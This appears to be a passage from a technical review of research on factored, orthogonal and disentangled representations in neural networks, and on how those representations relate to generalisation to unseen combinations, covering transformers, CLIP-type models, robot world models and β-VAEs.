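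The order of events could also arise because gradual training tends to pick up strong regularities before weak ones. In this world, the separate beliefs probably account for most of what is predictable, and the correlations refine them. A learner with no tendency to divide the world into parts might therefore also learn the separate beliefs first. Training a model in a world where the correlations matter more than the individual factors would help distinguish the two explanations.

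The evidence that the early representation is factored is also weaker than in the noise-free case. The noise experiment relies on counting the components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and the reported overlap tests used noise-free data. In the noise-free run, the activations briefly fell below the factored number of dimensions before settling into the factored arrangement, so a low count can also come from a simpler, unfinished representation. The count also ignores the remaining 5% of the variance, which could already contain some information about correlations.

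Structure and accuracy still conflict. Whatever produced the low-dimensional stage, a network that stopped training there would probably be fairly accurate about each part of the world but less accurate about which states occur together.

### The cost of ignoring interactions

In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) measures how much an observer loses by treating linked variables separately. Each episode of his task has one to four hidden variables, each with ten possible values. The values stay fixed for 30 steps, and at each step the observer receives five yes-or-no signals whose probabilities depend on the combination of values. The observer must name the value of one variable, the goal.

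Schwarcz compares two ideal observers. The joint observer keeps a probability for every combination, which means 10,000 probabilities for four variables. The naive observer keeps a separate belief about each variable and interprets every signal by averaging over the possible values of the others. Factorisation regret is the relative entropy between their beliefs about the goal variable at step t:

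regret_t = D(joint belief_t ‖ naive belief_t).

The naive observer has a harder problem than someone who works out the correct joint belief and then splits it, because it splits its belief at every step and interprets the next signal without the correlations it has already lost. Its errors therefore accumulate. The regret is zero with one variable, but it grows with the number of variables and the number of steps. With two variables, further signals pushed the naive observer's belief in the right answer below chance in a significant share of episodes.

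Schwarcz then trained two kinds of recurrent network to match the joint observer's belief about the goal, and gave both information about how the variables interacted. One was an LSTM with all its weights trained. The other was an echo state network, whose internal connections stay random while training adjusts only the output weights. The LSTM reached the joint observer's accuracy, while the echo state network levelled off at the naive observer's. This gap persisted when both networks had the same number of trainable weights, but disappeared when there was only one variable.

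Both networks output a separate belief for each variable, so separate outputs did not prevent optimal performance. The LSTM could correct each belief using its memory of earlier signals. The echo state network apparently could not, but matching the naive observer's accuracy does not show that it represents the variables separately inside. Training could also change the LSTM's memory but not the echo state network's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of factoring.

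A further experiment suggests a compromise between joint and factored representations. Schwarcz gave each variable its own learnable vectors and calculated the strength of an interaction from the vectors of the two variables involved:

z = k₁ · k₂′,

where k₁ describes how the first variable responds to others and k₂′ describes how the second affects them. The network stores information about each variable separately, together with a common rule for combining them, and it doesn't need a separate entry for every pair. It learned these vectors from reward and from reconstructing the signals.

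Schwarcz reserved a tenth of the variables for testing. During training, no two of them appeared in the same episode, and none was the goal. The network still learned to solve episodes containing only these variables, provided the world had enough variables overall. This is evidence that learning interactions can help with new combinations, but Schwarcz used only two variables at a time and told the network which ones were relevant.

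### Beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer can keep separate beliefs about two agents who influence each other, as people in a conversation do. If the observer sees every action and starts with uncorrelated beliefs about the agents, those beliefs stay uncorrelated however strongly the agents respond to each other. As with the traffic light, this is because the observer always knows what each agent was responding to.

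They also prove that any sequence with two streams of data can be described as the behaviour of two agents in a feedback loop. This does not guarantee a smaller representation, because the agents may be very complex, and the representation is much smaller only if the agents are small.

To test how many dimensions a factored representation saves, Ehrlich and colleagues simulated a game of telephone in which each agent passes its output to the next one in a ring. A belief about one agent assigns probabilities to nine combinations of three memory states and three actions. It takes eight dimensions because the probabilities sum to one. For N agents, the joint representation takes 9^N − 1 dimensions and the factored one takes 8N. With five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions for the joint representation and 40 for the factored one.

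The beliefs do not vary equally in all these dimensions, so the comparison uses the number of components needed to cover 95% of their variance. A joint representation would need 19 components for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The trained transformers matched the factored prediction to within one component in all three cases. For agents of another type, the networks used even fewer dimensions than the factored formula allows, probably because the beliefs about those agents never span the full space.

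The study also provides causal evidence, which the five-factor experiment lacks. Replacing the represented belief about one agent changed the network's predictions as it should, and partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. A separate representation can therefore make it possible to correct one belief at a time, although replacing beliefs did not work well for every process tested.

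Hiding one agent's actions links an observer's beliefs about the two agents. For example, someone who hears only one side of a telephone conversation has to guess what the other person said, and each guess ties their beliefs about one speaker to their beliefs about the other. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks on pairs of agents, with either all the actions visible or one agent's actions hidden. By exact calculation, the correct belief needed 8 dimensions when all the actions were visible and about 22 when either agent's were hidden.

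The trained networks followed the same pattern less precisely. They needed an average of 16 components (range 10 to 21) when everything was visible and 27 (range 12 to 42) when one agent was hidden. Although the ranges overlapped, the network with less information needed more components in all ten comparisons that used the same pair of agents. The most suitable representation therefore depends on what the network can observe as well as on how the world is built.

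### From synthetic worlds to large models

Synthetic worlds make these experiments possible because the researchers know every hidden state and can calculate the correct beliefs before training. They could predict a particular fractal or number of dimensions, which the networks could have failed to match. No one can calculate the correct belief about everything relevant to an ordinary paragraph of text, so researchers can't yet run the same test on a large language model.

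Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models also factor their representations, because a joint representation of a complicated world would not fit in the model. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that large models must compress somehow. They could also compress by ignoring rare combinations or using superposition. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that counting principal components would miss features stored in superposition. Other researchers argue that conventional training often produces fractured representations, in which knowledge that belongs together is scattered.

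It is also unclear how often real data meet the condition for lossless factoring. Text leaves out most of what its writers know and do, much as the hidden-action experiment left out one agent. The noise results suggest that networks may learn nearly factored representations when the condition fails only slightly, but nobody has measured how far language departs from it. A process can split into parts in more than one way, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not settle which split a transformer would learn.

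The five-factor experiments also can't show whether factoring helps a network learn from limited data. Shai and colleagues trained on batches of 25,000 sequences for up to 500,000 steps, so even a network that learned every combination of factors separately would have had plenty of examples of each. Factoring could matter more when examples are scarce, because what a network learns about one factor would apply to all its combinations with the others.

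No combinations of symbols were withheld from the five-factor networks' training either, so these networks never had to handle unseen combinations. A network with separate subspaces might handle them correctly, and under some theories the subspaces must be perpendicular for it to do so.

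## Linear, orthogonal features and unseen combinations

Whether a network can handle a combination it has never seen, such as a blue circle, depends partly on how it represents colour and shape. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues showed that an additive representation, where each factor's value contributes its own vector, can be enough. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network that handles every unseen combination must have an additive representation in which the vectors for different factors are orthogonal, or perpendicular.

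The motivating case is CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and learns to match them. To check whether a photograph contains a person, a user compares its vector with the vector for "a photo of a person". The same caption has to work for a cat sitting on a person, which is common in the training data, and for the uncommon case of a person sitting on a cat. The comparison is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's vector, so the caption acts as a linear readout, much like a linear probe.

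### Three requirements

In the proof, a fixed network maps each combination of factor values to one representation. Each factor has its own linear readout, which scores that factor's possible values and picks the highest-scoring one. We train the readouts on some combinations and test them on all combinations.

Uselis and colleagues require three things. First, every combination must be classifiable, meaning that the readouts jointly identify it in some region of the space. Second, readouts trained on any permitted subset must classify all the combinations correctly. The third requirement, which they call stability, is that readouts trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input. If one training set led to 90% confidence that an object is blue and another led to 60%, both answers could be correct, but the predictions would not be stable.

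The theorem covers factors with two values each and holds for two kinds of training set. The first is any set with more than half of the possible combinations. The second consists of one starting combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one factor. Ten factors give 1,024 combinations, so the first kind needs at least 513 of them and the second needs only 11.

### Training on three of four combinations

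With two factors, both kinds of training set contain three of the four combinations. Suppose we train on everything except the blue circle, and the representation has just two dimensions. Here are two possible arrangements:

| Combination | Perpendicular | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Blue circle (not in training) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |

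Both arrangements are additive. Changing red to blue always adds (2, 0). Changing a square to a circle always adds (0, 2) in the first arrangement and (−2, 1) in the second.

When a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns the readout towards the boundary with the widest gap on either side. In the perpendicular arrangement, this boundary between red and blue is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1. The blue circle's first coordinate is 2, so the readout correctly labels it blue. The boundary for shape is the horizontal line where the second coordinate is 1, and the blue circle is on the correct side of that too.

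In the slanted arrangement, the colour boundary is the same vertical line, because the red square is still the nearest red example to the blue square. But the blue circle's first coordinate is now 0, so the colour readout labels it red. The shape boundary runs halfway between the red square and the red circle, and the blue circle falls on the square's side, so the trained readouts together label it a red square.

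This failure happens even though a correct readout exists. The first coordinate plus twice the second equals 0 for both red objects and 2 for both blue objects. Training doesn't find this readout because the vertical line separates the three training examples by a wider gap.

A smaller departure from orthogonality would not reduce accuracy. If the colour and shape vectors have the same length, readouts trained on any three combinations classify the fourth correctly as long as the angle between the vectors is between 60 and 120 degrees. But unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the decision boundary and the network's confidence depend on which three combinations were used for training.

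### Why stability forces the geometry

The proof is easiest to follow with the smaller kind of training set. Suppose the starting combination is red. Then the only blue training example is the starting combination with its colour changed. The widest-gap boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, and the blue example must be one of them. We can scale the readout so that the nearest examples score +1 on the blue side and −1 on the red side.

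Each blue combination is the only blue example in at least one permitted training set. By stability, all these training sets produce the same readout, so every blue combination scores exactly +1, whatever its shape or size. By the same argument, every red combination scores −1.

The readout's weight vector points along the shortest line between the single blue example and the region spanned by the red ones. Uselis and colleagues prove that this line must end at the starting combination, which differs from the blue example only in colour. Changing red to blue therefore moves the representation by the same vector every time. Since this is true of every factor, the representation of a combination c = (c₁, …, c_k) is a sum of one vector per factor:

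z_c = u₁,c₁ + u₂,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k.

Here uᵢ,cᵢ is the vector for the value that factor i takes. Changing the shape leaves the colour score alone, so the shape vector can't have any component along the colour vector. For any two different factors i and j,

(uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀) · (uⱼ,₁ − uⱼ,₀) = 0.

The converse also holds for two-valued factors. If the representation is additive and orthogonal, training on any permitted subset gives the correct readouts. The combinations form pairs whose members differ only in colour. A subset with more than half of the combinations must contain at least one complete pair, which is enough to fix the direction for colour.

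Without stability, the theorem's conclusion does not follow, because a representation can move within its region without changing the answer. Perfect classification therefore does not guarantee that representations are additive. Uselis and colleagues give examples in which linear readouts classify every combination correctly, although sums of factor vectors account for as little as 32% of the variation. The claim in the paper's title that compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations relies on a definition that includes stability.

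Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. The proof also assumes that the network stays fixed while only the readouts are retrained. Developers usually train the network once on a single dataset, so they don't check whether another dataset would lead to the same predictions. The theorem is best read as describing an ideal that real networks may approach, and it doesn't quantify the accuracy a network loses by falling short of it.

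### How many dimensions the factors need

If every combination of the k factors' values must be classifiable, the representation needs at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has.

With two values per factor, each readout divides the space with one flat boundary. The k boundaries have to create at least 2^k regions, one for each combination. In d dimensions, they can create at most

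C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the k boundaries. This is less than 2^k whenever d is smaller than k. Three lines in a plane, for example, create at most seven regions, but three two-valued factors have eight combinations. Factors with more values can't need fewer dimensions, because a readout for all the values also has to distinguish any two of them.

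A factor doesn't necessarily need more than one dimension. A representation can place the factor's values at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on along a single line. If an object is at position z, the readout gives value j the score 2jz − j², which is highest for the value nearest to z. At position 2, for example, the first three values score 3, 4 and 3. The invented world of three colours, three shapes and three sizes therefore fits into three dimensions, one for each factor.

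A factored belief about the same world takes six dimensions because it has to store a probability for each value, whereas these readouts only have to identify the correct one. The minimum also rises if the readouts must give every correct value one fixed score and every incorrect value another. For k factors with n values each, the representation then needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which is seven in the invented world.

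Uselis and colleagues tested how close training comes to the lower limit by adjusting the representations and readouts together, without a network. They tried up to 10 factors with up to 96 values each, and looked for the smallest number of dimensions that gave 99% accuracy. That number was close to k with the usual cross-entropy loss, and about 2k with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question. Forcing the vectors to have length one, as CLIP does, added roughly one dimension.

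Most of the resulting representations were largely additive, with an R² of at least 0.7, and the vectors for different factors became closer to perpendicular as the number of factors increased. Ordinary training can therefore produce something like the predicted geometry without a direct incentive. These runs don't show how well the geometry works for new combinations, because they were designed to fit the combinations used in training.

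### How close image models come

The same researchers examined more than two dozen existing image models, including the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn by matching images to captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. They tested the models on three collections of images with known factors. PUG-Animal contains rendered animals that vary in species, background, size and texture. The other two are dSprites, which shows simple shapes, and MPI3D, which contains real images of objects.

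The researchers estimated the vector for "red" by subtracting the average representation of all images from the average representation of the red images. They did this for every value, then predicted each image's representation by adding the vectors for its values, and scored the predictions by R². They kept only the directions used by the readouts and rescaled them to have equal variance, so that one prominent factor could not dominate the score. In one illustration, a representation with no information about the second of two factors scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

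The measure of orthogonality was the average absolute cosine of the angles between factor vectors, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones. The baseline was a CLIP-type network with random weights.

| Measure | Trained models | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive fit, R² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Similarity between vectors for different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

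The trained models beat the random network on every dataset but are far from the ideal. An R² of around 0.5 is hard to interpret, since the illustration scored 0.564 with one factor missing. The similarity scores look better, since 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, but nearly perpendicular vectors are common in large spaces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models, have an average similarity of only about 0.03. The comparison with random weights is more informative, and it suggests that training makes the factors more nearly perpendicular.

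The vectors for a single factor usually varied in few directions, especially when the factor had a natural order. On dSprites, the vectors for the six sizes lay almost on a line, and those for the orientations formed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The vectors for factors such as animal species varied in more dimensions, perhaps because a species combines several simpler attributes.

Uselis and colleagues also tested whether additivity correlates with accuracy on unseen combinations. They trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² tended to be more accurate, and the random network was near the bottom on both measures. The trend held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where most models already had close to perfect accuracy.

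This is a correlation across models that differ in size, training data and training method. A better model may represent each factor more clearly, with less interference from irrelevant details of the image, which would raise both R² and accuracy. The variation that the factor vectors didn't explain was spread over many directions with none dominant, as noise would be. This fits the alternative explanation but doesn't establish it.

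Another limitation is that the combinations were known to be new only to the readouts. The image models might have seen some of them in their original training. Uselis and colleagues partly addressed this by using captions as readouts on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a collection of images described by an adjective and a noun. Both contain many unusual combinations that are unlikely to appear in the models' training captions, and the more additive models were again more accurate.

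### Robots in changed surroundings

A world model that guides a robot must predict what happens next and help choose an action. Such networks, called world action models, often start from a pretrained image or video generator (the backbone). Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, investigated why robots with some backbones cope much better than others when their surroundings look different.

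They took 40 clean scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 1,200 altered versions with different lighting, background, camera angle or sensor noise. None of these changes affects which action is correct. Before any robot training, they ran each pair through the backbone and recorded the displacement d, the difference between the two sets of activations. They then calculated the share of d outside the directions in which the clean scenes differ from one another:

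q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖².

P is the projection onto those directions. The average of q, which they call nuisance orthogonality, is 1 if the change in appearance is perpendicular to all the directions that distinguish the clean scenes. A linear readout that used only those directions would then give the same answer before and after the change, just as a colour readout should not change with shape.

Chun and colleagues compared these scores with the success rates of the trained robots under the same four kinds of change:

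| Backbone | Type | Nuisance orthogonality | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Image | 0.799 | 89.0% |
| Kiwi-Edit | Video | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| Ovis-U1 | Image | 0.772 | 72.9% |
| MAGI-1 | Video | 0.750 | 76.2% |
| OmniGen2 | Image | 0.746 | 77.3% |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | Video | 0.742 | 75.4% |
| FLUX.2, random weights | Image | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| FlashMotion | Video | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| Wan2.2 | Video | 0.594 | 46.5% |

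The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, or 0.79 without Wan2.2. It depends on the kind of change, ranging from 0.84 for backgrounds to 0.48 for lighting. Kiwi-Edit and FlashMotion are both adapted from Wan2.2, so the differences among these three can't be due only to the original architecture. They also differ in their further training, and FlashMotion connects to its action module differently.

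The two versions of FLUX.2 show that nuisance orthogonality can't fully explain success rates. For sensor noise, the randomly initialised version had an orthogonality score of 0.778 and the pretrained one 0.773, but their success rates were 62.0% and 94.9%. Pretraining evidently improves success in a way that this measure doesn't capture.

Training the robot also changes the representation. With FLUX.2, the variance among clean scenes grew by a factor of 13.4, while the two components of the displacement caused by changed appearance grew by factors of only 2.73 and 2.48. The effect of irrelevant changes therefore shrank relative to the differences between scenes. With Wan2.2, the variance among clean scenes grew by a factor of 4.42 and the two components by factors of 5.63 and 3.18, so the first became relatively larger and the second relatively smaller. A favourable arrangement may make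 it easier for later training to suppress irrelevant changes, but comparing two systems can't establish this.

Chun and colleagues describe their evidence as observational. They compared backbones with different scores but did not alter any backbone's orthogonality. The robots trained only on clean scenes, so the tests cover changed domains more than new combinations of familiar values. Still, the results suggest that a related kind of separation matters for networks that predict and act, at least in simulated manipulation tasks.

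### A world model with structure built in

In *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Chung, Yeung and colleagues (2026) manipulated the structure of internal representations by building one world model with a constraint that ordinary networks lack. The model's world is a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves, which gives 400 square-move pairs. They trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

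Vector symbolic architectures represent things as long vectors and combine them with simple arithmetic. In one version, each square and each move has its own long list of angles. The model predicts the next square by adding the move's angles to the current square's, so the same move always changes the angles by the same amounts. Suppose the model has never seen a move east from a particular square, but has seen the moves north, east and south that lead around to the same destination. If south exactly undoes north, the angles for those three moves add up to the angles for a single move east, so the model can predict where the unseen move leads.

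Addition is built into the architecture, but the model has to learn the angles between vectors. Its training loss penalises wrong predictions and opposite moves that don't cancel. A third term pushes the vectors for different squares towards being perpendicular. This differs from the orthogonality in the theorem, where the vectors for different factors are perpendicular.

Chung and colleagues compared the model with three ordinary networks of different sizes, which took a square and a move as input and had no built-in rule for combining them:

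| Test | Structured model | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 pairs | 96.3% | 80.0% to 80.25% |
| Pairs not in training | 87.5% | 0% to 1.25% |
| Position after 20 moves | 34.6% | 2.0% to 6.2% |
| Position after 20 moves, with correction | 61.4% | 5.4% to 8.4% |

The ordinary networks learned all 320 training pairs but got at most one of the other 80 right, so almost nothing they learned carried over to new moves. Making the networks larger barely helped.

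After every two moves, the "correction" in the last row replaces the predicted vector with the nearest vector from a list of known squares. It works because the vectors for different squares are far apart, so a small error rarely makes the wrong square the nearest. Over 100 moves, the structured model was right 1.8% of the time without correction and 38.6% with it. The correction needs a complete list of states, which would be impractical in a large world.

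This experiment is much better evidence of cause than a correlation across existing models, because Chung and colleagues chose the structure and gave all the models the same training pairs. But the structured model differs from the ordinary networks in both its architecture and its training loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment also used a world that suits the structure. On an open grid, a step east changes the position in the same way everywhere, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. Walls would break both rules, and so would a door that opens only after the robot has collected a key. A model that always adds the same angles for the same move would need another way to represent these exceptions.

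## Training networks to keep factors apart

Chung and colleagues got a more accurate grid model by building addition into its architecture and adjusting its training loss. An older line of research keeps an ordinary architecture and relies on the training objective alone to push the network towards a disentangled representation, in which separate coordinates correspond to separate factors. For example, one coordinate might encode an object's size and another its colour. If accuracy on unfamiliar data depends on this structure, networks with more disentangled representations should be more accurate on such data. Starting in 2018, several groups trained thousands of networks to test this.

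### The β-VAE

Most of these networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which have two parts. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from z. The encoder doesn't give exact values. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. In a version called the β-VAE, training maximises

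E[log p(x|z)] − β D(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. D is the relative entropy between the two, and β sets its weight. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

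For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the relative entropy is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, which gives a relative entropy of zero. A coordinate with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a relative entropy of about 2.3, which becomes a penalty of 9.2 after multiplying by a β of 4. Training therefore favours using a coordinate only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Because p(z) treats the coordinates as independent, the penalty also discourages redundancy between them. Researchers hoped that the description of an image with the lowest penalty would use one coordinate per factor.

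*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared the β-VAE with five related methods, some of which directly penalise dependence between coordinates. Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the random draws less correlated. But they made the coordinates of the means, which researchers usually use as the representation, more correlated in all but one of the methods examined.

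### Scoring disentanglement

Suppose objects are red or blue and square or circular, with all four combinations equally common. Colour and shape then each carry one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between a factor and a coordinate is how much of the factor's uncertainty the coordinate removes. Each factor's gap is the difference between its highest and second-highest mutual information with any coordinate, divided by the factor's total uncertainty. The mutual information gap (MIG) score is the average of these gaps over all factors.

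| First coordinate; second coordinate | Bits about colour | Bits about shape | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour; shape | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | 1 |
| colour; colour + shape | 1; 0.5 | 0; 0.5 | 0.5 |
| colour + shape; colour − shape | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0 |

The sum of colour and shape removes half a bit of uncertainty about the colour, because a sum of 0 or 2 determines the colour, while a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it.

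A linear probe could recover both factors perfectly from any of the three representations. In the last one, changing the colour moves the representation by (1, 1) and changing the shape moves it by (1, −1). These vectors are perpendicular, so the last representation satisfies the theorem on orthogonal factors as the first does, although its MIG is 0. MIG measures whether factors line up with individual coordinates. This alignment helps a decision tree, which splits on one coordinate at a time, but makes no difference to a linear readout.

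Other scores measure different properties. To compute the FactorVAE score, researchers hold one factor fixed, vary the rest, and check whether the coordinates reveal which factor was fixed. For DCI disentanglement, they train a predictor, often built from decision trees, for each factor and check whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor. Locatello and colleagues found that five of the six scores they tested were correlated with one another, more strongly on some datasets than on others.

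### Why images alone do not identify the factors

Suppose images vary only in an object's size and brightness, z₁ and z₂, which follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The coordinates u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One decoder could draw images from z₁ and z₂, and another could convert u₁ and u₂ back to size and brightness and draw the same images with the same frequencies. But a change in size alone changes both u₁ and u₂. A network that learns only from the images cannot determine which pair of coordinates is right, however many images it receives.

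Locatello and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors whose values follow a continuous distribution with a density. Infinitely many other sets of coordinates have the same distribution as the true factors, with every coordinate depending on every factor. No method can therefore find the disentangled representation for arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions about both the network and the data.

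The theorem does not rule out success on particular kinds of data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for, and that some networks may tend toward the right solution. For example, the transformers that separated five hidden factors without labels had information about how each factor developed over time.

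To see how often ordinary training keeps factors apart, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The best-scoring settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when reused with the same dataset and metric, but 54.9% of the time when both changed. The researchers found no reliable way to tell without labels which runs had succeeded.

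Pairs of images can supply the missing information. If two images differ only in size, a representation based on z₁ and z₂ changes in one coordinate, while one based on u₁ and u₂ changes in both. The network can learn from this without being told which factor changed. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, trained β-VAEs with and without such pairs on pictures of a robot finger and a cube. Of the networks trained with pairs, 29% had DCI scores above 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Networks trained without pairs learned entangled representations.

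### Learning from fewer examples

A readout should need fewer labelled examples when the representation is disentangled. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training readouts to recover the factors from 100 labelled examples and from 10,000, then dividing the accuracy with 100 by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is a limited measure, though, because it can be high even when accuracy is poor with both numbers of examples.

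In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) got a different result with a harder task, which used puzzles based on a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant, so all the objects in a row might have the same colour. The network must identify these factors and choose the missing image from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders, then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's representations.

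Early in training, networks with more disentangled representations were more accurate, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. Since most of the encoders reconstructed images well, the differences in accuracy probably came from how they arranged the information. By the end of training, the correlation with disentanglement had weakened, and reconstruction error was the better predictor.

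The "few examples" here were as many as 640,000 puzzles, because the early period lasted up to 20,000 training steps with 32 new puzzles in each. Early accuracy correlated strongly with the FactorVAE score, which mainly measures whether each coordinate responds to just one factor, but only weakly with MIG. The puzzles require comparing one factor across several images, which is probably easier when other factors don't affect the relevant coordinates. Recovering a single factor from a single image involves no such comparison, which may be why Locatello and colleagues found no benefit.

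*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on one of the two datasets, using encoders trained on pairs of images. It again found a benefit only when the reasoning networks had seen relatively few puzzles. In both studies, the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles, so the results show how quickly the networks learned, not how accurate they would be on unfamiliar data.

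### Whether the encoder has seen the new data

Dittadi and colleagues tested 1,080 β-VAEs directly on unfamiliar data. They used one million simulated images that varied in seven factors: three robot joint angles, a cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. They trained the encoders on eight cube colours and trained readouts to predict the other six factors. They then tested the readouts on images with the cube's colour changed or on photographs of a real robot.

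| Test images | Familiar to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cube colours that the readout had not seen | Yes | Strong for decision trees, mild for small neural networks |
| Cube colours that neither part had seen | No | Weaker, but still noticeable for decision trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

The first result fits the theory. If colour has its own coordinate, changing a red cube to a blue one doesn't change the position coordinates, so a position readout trained only on red cubes still works on blue ones. But training a disentangled encoder doesn't determine how it will encode a colour it has never processed, and it may produce misleading values for position as well as colour.

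Decision trees benefited more than neural networks because they examine one coordinate at a time, while a neural network can learn to combine coordinates if it has enough data. The link with DCI may also result partly from how DCI is defined, since it depends on how useful each coordinate is to a predictor.

Disentanglement might not have caused the better accuracy. Among the encoders trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better, so their representations may also have contained more information. Adding noise to the training images, a more direct intervention, substantially improved accuracy on data new to the encoder but made no difference on data it had seen. With noisy training images, readouts located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis.

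Separating the factors also had a drawback. In the real world, the finger can't pass through the cube, so the joint angles limit where the cube can be. The highly disentangled models lost this link between factors, as factored beliefs can, and generated images in which the fingertip passed through the cube or the floor. Less successful disentanglement can cause the opposite problem. Träuble and colleagues found in 2021 that when factors are correlated in the training data, the coordinates that disentanglement methods learn tend to reflect the correlation.

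### Unseen combinations

Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained three kinds of VAE on synthetic images and withheld some combinations of factor values. According to a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), highly disentangled VAEs generalised when only one combination of all the factors was missing, but failed when a combination of just some factors was missing at every value of the others. If the factors were colour, shape and size, the first case would be withholding only large red triangles, and the second would be withholding red triangles of every size.

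Montero and colleagues then bypassed the encoder by giving the decoder the true factor values, but the decoder still failed on the harder combinations. Even a perfectly disentangled representation was not enough, because the decoder had not learned to combine the factors correctly. For example, a decoder could learn to draw red squares and blue triangles without learning a rule that also draws red triangles.

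*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested several hundred VAEs on unfamiliar combinations of shape and size, and found that classification accuracy was also generally low and often no better than chance. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), two earlier studies found that disentanglement in VAEs was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with compositional generalisation.

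Schott and colleagues found similar results in a broader comparison. Models had moderate success on some simple artificial images but did much worse on more realistic images and in harder tests. Models also tend to predict familiar values for factors outside the training range, and disentanglement offers no obvious way to prevent this.

How factors combine may also matter. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites 2024 work by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models failed when factors interacted. Rotation and shape interact, for instance, because rotating a square by 45 degrees changes its outline while rotating a circle does not. A decoder has to learn this interaction even if the representation keeps the two factors perfectly separate.

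### How unfamiliar the combinations are

Studies have used "unseen combination" for tests of very different difficulty. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measure the difficulty by how many labelled factor values a test image shares with the most similar training image, and they set a minimum, c, for this number. With three factors, c = 2 means that every test image matches some training image on at least two factors. With c = 1, some test images match on only one.

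A network can pass the easier test without separating all the factors. Suppose it represents colour and shape jointly, so that "red triangle" is a single item. It can recognise a large red triangle if it was trained on small red triangles and other large objects. If it was trained on no red triangles of any size, it has no item for that combination. A network that represents colour and shape separately could in principle recognise the object in both cases.

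Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets. Accuracy usually fell as c fell. No model generalised properly to values it had never seen (c = 0), although almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Earlier studies had used both easy and hard versions of the test, which probably explains part of their disagreement.

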